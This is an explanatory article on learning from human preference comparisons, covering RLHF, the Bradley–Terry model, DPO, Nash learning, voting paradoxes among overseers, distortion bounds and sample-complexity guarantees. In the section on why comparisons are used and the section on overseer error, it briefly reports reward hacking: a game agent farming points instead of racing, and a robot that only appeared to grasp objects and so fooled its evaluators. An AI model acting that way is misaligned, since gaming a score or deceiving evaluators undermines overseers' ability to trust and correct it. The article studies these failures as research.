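# Learning a human overseer's most preferred policy from few comparisons, and the effect of overseer error

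## Background: training a system by asking a person to compare its behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer system by repeatedly asking a person which of two samples of its behaviour is better. A learning algorithm uses the answers to estimate what the person wants and to find a way of acting that the person would choose over the alternatives, without anyone having to write a formula for good behaviour. Most engineers now call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider term, since it also covers ratings, corrections and written comments, and traces the comparison-based version to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The method became famous at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had trained this way.

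The person who answers is called the overseer, though in practice this may be a team of paid contractors. Their time is expensive, so researchers want the system to learn from few answers. People also make mistakes, so researchers want to know what the system learns from wrong answers.

### The decision process

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the setting with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's current temperature, and the *action* is turning the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools according to a rule called the *transition*, which the thermostat does not control. Transitions may involve chance, so the general definition gives a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching the next state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the present state and action. The number of steps in one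 run is the *horizon*, H.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability π(a | s) of each action, in every state. "Heater on below 70°F, otherwise off" is a policy. Flipping a coin is also a policy, and an untrained thermostat behaves roughly that way. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. Suppose the heater adds two degrees per step, the room loses one degree per step when the heater is off, and H is 4. If the room starts at 65°F, the first policy produces temperatures of 65, 67, 69 and 71, with the heater on for the first three steps and off for the fourth.

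Since both the policy and the surroundings can involve chance, one policy can produce many different trajectories. The probability of any one of them is a product of the chance of the starting state, of each action and of each transition:

$$\Pr(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\cdot\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\cdot P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdot\pi(a_2\mid s_2)\cdots P(s_H\mid s_{H-1},a_{H-1})\cdot\pi(a_H\mid s_H).$$

An overseer who watches a run sees only a sample of the policy's behaviour, and a good policy can perform badly in a single run by chance.

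In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer also supplies a *reward*, a number for each step. Lambert's thermostat earns 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, so the trajectory above earns 2 in total. The learner tries out actions and adjusts its policy to raise the total it can expect. (Many versions count later rewards for less than earlier ones.)

Most of the same vocabulary applies to chatbots. The state is the user's prompt and the action is the entire response. The run usually ends there, because in the standard set-up the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A trajectory is then a prompt and its response.

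### Why ask for comparisons

A thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but for most tasks that people care about, a designer can only write down something that usually goes along with success. A learner may then find ways to score well without succeeding. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

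Another way to convey a task is to demonstrate it, but this requires someone who can do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. A person can recognise when such a robot moves correctly but could hardly demonstrate the movements. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

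Judging behaviour is easier than writing a reward for it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of an evaluator's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, using a formula based on backward rotation, height and two other measurements, and they considered the resulting flip much less elegant. This is only one task, and the method's inventors chose it. The method saved the evaluator time because they had to watch only a small part of the robot's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience.

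Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons between two clips were easier for people to give than marks in some domains and just as useful for learning, even though a mark carries more information. However, a comparison shows only which option the overseer prefers. Lambert notes that the chosen response need only be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

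To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs some assumption about how the overseer chooses answers. The most general description is a *preference function* $\mathbb{T}(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, the probability that the overseer chooses trajectory τ₁ over τ₂. Without further assumptions, the probabilities for different pairs could be unrelated, and answers about one pair would not help with another.

The usual remedy is older than machine learning. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of application for such methods. The Bradley–Terry model gives each trajectory a single score r(τ) and lets the difference between two scores fix the probability:

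$$\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2))}}.$$

The symbol ≻ means "the overseer chooses the first over the second", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two trajectories have equal scores, the overseer has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A score difference of 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, that the overseer chooses the higher-scoring trajectory. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. If an overseer's scores for the thermostat were the same as its rewards, the overseer would choose the run that earned 2 over a run that earned nothing about seven times in eight. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's odds of winning.

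Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero, and we can learn only the difference between two trajectories' scores from comparisons. The model allows for inconsistent answers, which help us measure that difference. If an overseer picks τ₁ 73% of the time, we can work out the size of the difference, but if they always pick it, we learn only that τ₁ scores higher.

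These are still strong assumptions. A single number must capture everything the overseer cares about in a trajectory, and the chance of a mistake must fall towards zero as the difference in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted the second assumption. They reasoned that human raters have some constant rate of error however obvious the choice, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is a coin flip. With that change, the predicted probability of an answer never exceeds 95%, and a score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring trajectory a 71% chance of being preferred instead of 73%.

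### The training pipeline

The standard recipe for training a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The developers collect comparisons of its responses, fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, and then train the policy to score well on that reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern in 2022, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the policy training, according to Lambert.

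The reward model is a function, normally a large neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. For each comparison, call the response that the overseer chose $y_c$ and the one that the overseer rejected $y_r$. The fitting procedure adjusts the network to make the sum of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\big)$$

over all comparisons as small as possible, which is the same as making the overseer's actual answers as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. If the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, the comparison contributes 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the contribution is 1.31, and the procedure shifts the scores accordingly.

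Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has ever seen. This is how a few hundred or a few thousand answers can steer a very long training run, and it is also a source of risk, because the scores on unfamiliar behaviour are guesses. Developers of language models therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy π is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

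where the first term is the average score, π_ref is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities have moved apart. A large β keeps the policy close to home. A small β allows more *optimisation pressure*, a stronger push towards high scores.

In games and robotics, the stages usually run as a loop. The policy improves and produces new trajectories, the overseer compares some of them, and the system refits the reward model. OpenAI's backflip system chose the pairs on which its predictions were most uncertain, to learn more from each answer. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is fitted to predict comparisons accurately but then used to train a policy, and a model that predicts comparisons well may still lead to a mediocre policy.

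A more recent variant leaves out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Turning this round expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

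$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z(x) is awkward to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. The probability of each of the person's answers then depends only on the policy and the starting model, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and the data still contain any mistakes in the person's answers.

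Both routes are still routinely taught, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers them in a single chapter. However, comparisons are now only part of a language model's training. For mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on automatic checks of whether an answer is right.

### Sample complexity and regret

Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. Theorists have two measures of how efficiently an algorithm learns.

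*Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons, or of runs, that an algorithm needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Write π* for the overseer's most preferred policy, one that the overseer would choose at least half the time against any other, and $\mathbb{T}(\pi^*,\pi)$ for the probability that a trajectory from π* beats a trajectory from π. The sample complexity N(ε, δ) is the smallest number of comparisons after which the algorithm returns a policy $\hat\pi$ with

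$$\Pr\big[\,\mathbb{T}(\pi^*,\hat\pi)-\tfrac12\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learned policy loses to the best one at most 55% of the time, with 99% confidence. Where there is a reward, theorists often measure the shortfall in expected reward instead.

*Regret* adds up the shortfall of every policy that the algorithm tries along the way. In the version of Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, the algorithm picks two policies in each round, runs each of them once, and receives a one-bit answer about the two trajectories. After K rounds the regret is

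$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(\mathbb{T}(\pi^*,\pi_{k,i})-\tfrac12\Big).$$

If the best policy would beat both of the tried policies 70% of the time, the round adds 0.2 to the regret for each, 0.4 in total. An algorithm that never improved would keep adding 0.4 every round. If an algorithm learns, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, K. If regret grows like √K, a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times the regret, so the average regret per round falls to a tenth.

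Which measure matters depends on the application. In a simulator, bad trial runs do no harm, so the number of questions is the measure that matters. When the trials are treatments given to patients, every poor policy leaves patients worse off, so regret is the more natural measure.

### Random and systematic error

*Random error* consists of mistakes that favour neither side and therefore average out over many answers. An overseer who occasionally presses the wrong button makes errors of this kind. Suppose the overseer picks the worse trajectory three times in ten, whatever the trajectories look like. One answer is right 70% of the time, but the majority of 25 independent answers is right about 98% of the time. Random error therefore slows learning by increasing the number of comparisons needed.

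*Systematic error* pushes judgements in the same direction whenever a particular feature is present. A teacher who unknowingly favours neat handwriting will overrate the neat essays in every pile. If that teacher prefers a neat but weaker essay seven times in ten, then by the same arithmetic the majority of 25 judgements is wrong about 98% of the time, and more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

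*Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that when OpenAI trained models to summarise texts, the people comparing the summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the models ended up writing summaries as long as the limit allowed. Whether that preference is an error depends on what the reader wants. Long summaries may suit a reader who wants full coverage but not one who wants brevity, and collecting more comparisons from the same people would not remove the bias.

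As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human judgements as "high-noise and low-bias" and judgements by AI systems as low-noise and high-bias. This can hold only as a comparison between the two, because Lambert also lists several biases in human data, including preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user.

### The usual aim

Chen and colleagues state the goal of the field as learning "the optimal policy which is most preferred by the human overseer". This goal is precise, but it doesn't require the overseer to be right. Regret is defined using the overseer's own probabilities, so an algorithm can reduce its regret per round to zero while learning to do something that the overseer misjudges.

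Describing that failure requires a second score, the *true reward*, which measures how good behaviour is by the intended standard. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people using the usual approach tacitly assume that the score behind the overseer's answers and the true reward lead to the same best policy. In 2017, OpenAI's researchers found a case where they led to different policies. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth.

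## What it means for a policy to be most preferred

An overseer compares trajectories, but the learner has to settle on a policy. Chen and colleagues bridge the gap by averaging the preference function over the runs of two policies:

$$\mathbb{T}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1\sim\pi_1,\;\tau_2\sim\pi_2}\big[\mathbb{T}(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big].$$

The score of π₁ against π₂ is the probability that a run from π₁ beats a run from π₂. A most preferred policy π* scores at least 1/2 against every policy. The definition has to allow ties because every policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a policy that wins 51% of comparisons against every other policy qualifies just as much as one that wins 99%.

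Chen and colleagues let π* and the policies it is compared with use the whole history of a run. In ordinary reinforcement learning the current state is enough, because no later action can change the rewards already earned. An overseer who judges whole runs may care how the parts fit together. Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the kitchen or the bedroom at random, cleans that room, goes to the hall and then cleans one more room. The overseer prefers a run that covers both rooms to one that doesn't, and otherwise chooses at random. A policy that uses only the robot's current location, the hall, picks the uncleaned room half the time. A policy that also uses the starting room always picks the uncleaned room, and the overseer chooses its run over the first policy's 75% of the time.

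### Winning often and scoring highly

Under the Bradley–Terry model every trajectory has a score, so one might expect the most preferred policy to be the one with the highest expected score. When outcomes involve chance, this can fail. Policy A always earns 4. Policy B earns 0 with probability 0.6 and 40 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 16. The overseer nevertheless chooses A's run with probability

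$$0.6\,\sigma(4)+0.4\,\sigma(-36)\approx 0.59.$$

A run of B that earns 40 points is practically certain to win a comparison, but a run that earned 10 would be almost as certain to win. The other 30 points raise B's mean score but barely affect how often it wins. If A and B are the only options, A is most preferred, but an algorithm that maximises expected score picks B.

This flattening is another reason for a policy to use the history. For example, a rival might always earn 4 points, and the last step of a run might offer a coin flip to gain or lose 5. A policy that already has 8 points wins 98% of the time if it declines the flip and 63% if it accepts. A policy with no points wins 2% of the time if it declines and 37% if it accepts. The better action therefore depends on the points earned earlier, even though the flip doesn't change the expected score.

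The two goals agree when a policy can produce the best trajectory every time. A chatbot can nearly do this, since it chooses its own response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that both goals lead to the same response if the Bradley–Terry model holds without ties and the penalty for drifting from the starting model shrinks to zero.

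When the allowed policies are restricted, the one with the highest expected score can lose to another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Any policy must give the 0-point response twice the probability of the 2.20-point response. The highest expected score, 0.73, comes from using only those two responses. But the policy that always gives the 0.69-point response is preferred to that mixture, though only narrowly, with probability 50/99. They note that a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model can have the same effect as a restriction.

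### Cycles and mixed policies

Suppose the overseer chooses behaviour X over Y 70% of the time, Y over Z 70% of the time, and Z over X 70% of the time. Whichever behaviour the learner settles on, there is another that the overseer would choose over it in seven comparisons out of ten. No scores can reproduce these answers, because X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. However, a policy that picks one of the three at random, with equal chances, holds its own against X:

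$$\tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac13(0.3)+\tfrac13(0.7)=0.5.$$

The three terms correspond to the policy drawing X, Y and Z. By symmetry, it also scores 50% against Y and against Z.

Voting theorists call an option a *Condorcet winner* if it beats every rival, meaning that it wins more than half of its comparisons with each. The cycle has no Condorcet winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed a weaker standard for systems such as search engines, which can learn from users' choices between two rankings of the same results. The paper defines a *von Neumann winner* as a policy, possibly a mixed one, that no rival beats. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only von Neumann winner.

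A von Neumann winner always exists in a finite problem, and the proof comes from game theory. Imagine two players who each choose a policy. The overseer compares one run from each, and the first player's payoff is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, $M(\pi_1,\pi_2)=2\,\mathbb{T}(\pi_1,\pi_2)-1$. The second player's payoff is the negative of this. Let w and u be the probabilities with which the players mix their policies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

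$$\max_{w}\min_{u}\,w^{\top}Mu=\min_{u}\max_{w}\,w^{\top}Mu=v,$$

so neither player suffers from having to reveal a mixture before the other chooses. The game is also symmetric: swapping the players only reverses the sign of the payoff. Whatever the first player can guarantee, the second can guarantee too, which forces v = −v and hence v = 0. The first player therefore has a mixture w whose payoff is at least 0 against every rival, and such a mixture wins at least half the time.

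Chen and colleagues' most preferred policy is a von Neumann winner, although they list its existence as an assumption, which makes it look as if they are assuming a Condorcet winner. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the assumption always holds, because Chen and colleagues allow randomised policies. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, even counting those that use the history, and the learner can draw one at the start of each run and follow it to the end.

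This is a weak sense of "most preferred". In the cycle above, the equal mixture only ties with X, Y and Z. Each run it produces is one of those three behaviours, and for each behaviour there is another that the overseer would prefer 70% of the time.

Preferences between policies can form a cycle even when the overseer judges individual outputs consistently. Munos and colleagues describe three policies that each pick a number at random, the first from {2, 4, 9}, the second from {1, 6, 8} and the third from {3, 5, 7}. The overseer always prefers the larger number. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Cycles can also arise when overseers attend to different features in different pairs.

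### Training towards an equilibrium

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the preference game, it is an equilibrium for both players to use a von Neumann winner, so an algorithm that finds equilibria also finds most preferred policies. Munos and colleagues call this approach Nash learning from human feedback. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, a network that can represent cycles. It takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would pick the first.

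The obvious way to train a policy is to let it play against its current self, but this can go round in circles. If the policy mostly plays X, the best reply is Z. The best reply to Z is Y, and the best reply to Y is X again. With suitable algorithms, the average of all the past policies still approaches the equilibrium, but storing many old copies of a large language model is expensive. Munos and colleagues wanted the latest policy itself to settle down. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent $\tilde\pi_t$ that blends the current policy π_t with the starting model π_ref. At each step it raises the probability of responses that do well against this opponent:

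$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta_t\,\mathbb{T}(y,\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

Here η_t is the step size and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty now applies to both players, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. After T steps, the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). This bound roughly halves when the number of steps doubles, and quadruples when β is halved.

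The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, which a neural network doesn't do. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with adjustable parameters, as in a network. It finds that simple self-play converges but may be unstable, and it adds a stabilising step for which convergence is also guaranteed.

Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise texts and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The judge preferred their best Nash-MD model to a conventionally trained one 60% of the time. They caution that this comparison isn't fair, since one method learned from a preference model and the other from a reward model. A more informative comparison, within their own family of methods, shows that a model can reliably beat one fixed opponent and still lose to another. A model trained only to beat the starting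 model did so 94% of the time, but it lost to the best Nash-MD model 84% of the time.

### Several overseers

The overseer of a commercial chatbot is a crowd, so $\mathbb{T}$ is the probability that a randomly chosen member picks the first trajectory. Cycles can arise in a crowd even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the people rank X above Y above Z, a third rank Y above Z above X, and a third rank Z above X above Y. Then two thirds choose X over Y, two thirds Y over Z, and two thirds Z over X. This is the Condorcet paradox, and asking more people from the same population doesn't remove it.

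Liu and colleagues require only that a score rank one response above another whenever a majority does. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a score exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also calculate how common cycles are. With three responses, each person has one of six possible rankings. If every division of the population among these six is equally likely, about 6% of divisions produce a cycle.

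For larger numbers, they consider m overseers, at least three, who independently rank n responses. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. A more general version, the Luce model, gives each response a positive weight. Each overseer ranks from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The same kind of bound holds if the weights stay between fixed limits, but the constants then depend on those limits and on m.

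Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability that one exists shrinks like $n^{1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$, where m is the number of overseers and ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three overseers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times rarer. For odd m, the rate approaches 1/n as m grows. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response only if there is a Condorcet winner. They conclude that Nash learning will usually keep a variety of responses, while a policy that maximises a fitted score collapses onto one.

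This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Under the Luce model, a random person ranks a response with weight λ above one with weight λ′ with probability λ/(λ+λ′), which is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score. The whole population therefore has no cycles. Cycles appear in a small, fixed panel because it departs by chance from the population's majority on some close pairs, and bounded weights make close pairs plentiful as n grows. The result may be quite different for a factual question with one clearly correct answer. A cycle can also be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all.

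### One set of votes, three outcomes

Liu and colleagues give another example in which the methods disagree even though there is no cycle. Five overseers rank three replies: gentle, vague and blunt. From best to worst, two overseers rank them gentle, vague, blunt, and the other three rank them blunt, gentle, vague. Blunt beats each of the other replies by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and a Nash equilibrium always selects it.

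A Bradley–Terry score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair selects gentle. Gentle wins all its comparisons with vague and 40% of those with blunt, an average of 70%, while blunt averages only 60%. The fitted scores rank the replies by these averages, as does a voting method called the Borda count. The best fit implies that gentle beats blunt about 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. If the developers had never collected comparisons with vague, which all five overseers rank below gentle, the fitted score would have selected blunt.

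Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each reply to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. Comparisons alone don't determine those shares, but they set an upper limit on each. Anyone whose favourite is gentle will choose it over every alternative, so the share of such people can't exceed gentle's worst win rate, which is 40%. The worst win rates of vague and blunt are 0% and 60%. Their rule makes each reply's probability proportional to its worst win rate.

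| Rule | Gentle | Vague | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Proportional to worst win rate | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The proportional rule recovers the true shares exactly in this case, but it can't do so in general, because different populations can produce identical win rates. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of options. They also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always select a Condorcet winner. In the table, always selecting the Condorcet winner, blunt, gives two of the five overseers no share.

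Kim and colleagues argue for proportionality by pointing to near-ties. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two replies, both a fitted score and a Nash equilibrium select it every time, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the outcome. However, the proportional rule's recommendations win less often. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, they would beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the fitted score and 77% for Nash learning. But the other two methods gave at least one group's favourite zero probability, while the proportional rule gave every group at least 49% of its share, on average over repeated trials.

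Dudík and colleagues object to the Borda count because adding copies of an option can change the Borda winner, whereas a von Neumann winner stays unbeaten. The choice between the two also matters in practice. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) compares several definitions of a winner on a collection of preference matrices, and in about 22% of the matrices the von Neumann winner gives the Borda winner zero probability.

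### How much average satisfaction comparisons can secure

These rules count how many people prefer an option and leave out how much each person cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value this can lose. They assume each user values each option between 0 and 1 and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The number κ sets how reliably answers follow values. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, users may get only half the average value that was possible.

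If each user answers only one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

The bound is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 5.00 for κ = 10. It gets worse as users become more reliable, because their occasional inconsistency is what distinguishes a mild preference from a strong one.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best option. With κ = 5, for example, just under a fifth of users value option a at 1 and every other option at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses a, and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time, so together they choose a in exactly half of its comparisons. All other pairs are also ties. Even infinitely many answers therefore can't identify a as the best option, although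 its average value to users is 0.20 and that of each other option is 0.08. Asking each user several questions could help, since the same people would keep choosing a. But the bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to an option that loses to all the others, including fitted scores and Nash learning.

Nash learning achieves the bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half the time against the allowed policy with the highest average value. An advantage of d for some user adds at most κd/4 to the probability of winning, while a disadvantage of d subtracts at least (σ(κ) − ½)d. The policy's average value therefore falls short of the highest by a factor of at most D(κ), the ratio of these two rates. The guarantee holds however the developers choose the pairs and however close they keep the policy to the starting model.

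A fitted score has a distortion of at most D(κ)² if the policy can move freely. When κ is large, the distortion is at least about κ, which is roughly twice the optimal distortion. With a limit on drift from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially in κ. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with options a, b and c, where c dominates the comparison data but the starting model almost never produces it. The scores of a and b then depend mostly on how each fares against c. A tiny minority who love b can lift its score above that of a, which most people value slightly more. Because the limit on drift rules out c, the policy produces b, which is worthless to nearly everyone. If the developers also choose the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed κ. It is an open question whether such extreme losses can occur when the compared responses come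 from the starting model, as they often do in practice.

All these figures describe worst cases, and they assume that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how a system can do better when it has information about its users. If half the users value only one response and the other half value only another, any policy that ignores who the user is gives an average of 0.5, while one that matches the response to the user gives 1. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per user and achieves the bound D(κ) within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons,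 the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

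## How many comparisons are needed when the overseer model is correct

Suppose a developer has only two policies and wants to know which one the overseer prefers. The developer runs each policy once, asks the overseer to compare the two runs, and repeats this n times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits how far the observed win rate p̂ is likely to stray from the true win rate p:

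$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge t)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Telling a 55% win rate from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 740 comparisons. Setting both t and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives this number, n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²). Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples it to about 2,950, and a gap of one point takes more than 18,000. The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε², where ε is the gap, and a better statistical test can lower only the constant factor.

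Most learning problems involve far more than two policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or over a million, policies that assign one action to each state. Even a knockout tournament, with 740 comparisons per match, would take nearly 800 million answers. A practical algorithm therefore has to use answers about one pair of policies to learn about others, which requires a model of the overseer. The results below assume that this model is correct, meaning that the overseer's answers may be random but follow probabilities of the assumed form.

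The first guarantees covered problems small enough for the learner to keep a separate record for every state. Novoseller and colleagues (2020) proved that their algorithm's regret eventually grows more slowly than the number of steps, but not how soon. Xu and colleagues (2020) gave the first bound for a finite number of runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) lists this bound's leading term as H²S²A/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. The bound needs strong assumptions, including that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) instead assumed that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of known features. All these algorithms become impractical when there are many states,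 as with a chatbot, which has a separate state for every possible prompt.

### Preference-based optimistic planning

Chen and colleagues gave the first guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of states. Their algorithm, preference-based optimistic planning, starts with a set of candidate preference functions and a set of candidate transition rules. They assume each set contains the true one.

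Each round begins by fitting the preference function to all earlier answers by least squares. Write o_t = 1 if the overseer chose the first run in round t, and o_t = 0 otherwise. The estimate in round k is the candidate that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}\big(\mathbb{T}'(\tau_{t,1},\tau_{t,2})-o_t\big)^2.$$

Other candidates may fit almost as well, so the algorithm also keeps a *confidence set*. This contains every candidate whose predictions for the past pairs differ from the estimate's by squared differences that add up to no more than a fixed limit. The limit is large enough that the true preference function stays in the set with high probability. The uncertainty about a new pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement between any two members of the set about that pair.

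The algorithm handles the transitions in a similar way, but it never observes a reward. It therefore can't fit a transition rule by checking how well the rule predicts future reward, as ordinary learners often do. Chen and colleagues instead look for the function of the next state whose predicted average differs most among the remaining transition rules, then fit the rules to the observed values of that function.

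Next, the algorithm discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats. It keeps a policy π only if, against every rival π₀,

$$\text{estimated win rate of }\pi\text{ against }\pi_0+\text{uncertainty}\;\ge\;\tfrac12,$$

where the uncertainty covers both the overseer's preferences and the transitions. This benefit of the doubt is what makes the method "optimistic". From the policies that remain, the algorithm picks the pair with the greatest uncertainty, runs both policies, asks the overseer to compare the runs, and starts the next round.

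For example, suppose there are three policies, A, B and C. The algorithm estimates that C wins 30% of its comparisons with A, plus or minus 10 points. The top of that range is 40%, which is below 50%, so the algorithm eliminates C. It estimates that B wins 48% of its comparisons with A, plus or minus 15 points. Either could be better, so the algorithm keeps both and asks the overseer to compare them next.

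Choosing the most uncertain pair keeps regret low. Let π be one of the two policies that the algorithm runs. Because π remains a candidate, its estimated win rate against the most preferred policy π* is at least ½ minus the uncertainty about that pair. The true win rate can be lower than this estimate by up to the same amount, so π's shortfall is at most about twice the uncertainty. With high probability π* also remains a candidate, so the algorithm could have run π against π* and chose a pair at least as uncertain. A round can therefore have high regret only if its pair was very uncertain, and comparing such a pair gives the learner a lot of information.

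### The Eluder dimension and the regret bound

The number of comparisons needed depends on how many times the overseer's answers can surprise the learner. The *Eluder dimension* of a set of functions measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input can still bring a surprise, because two functions in the set nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but disagree on the new one. Wang and colleagues describe it as the number of mistakes a learner must make, in the worst case, to identify an unknown function.

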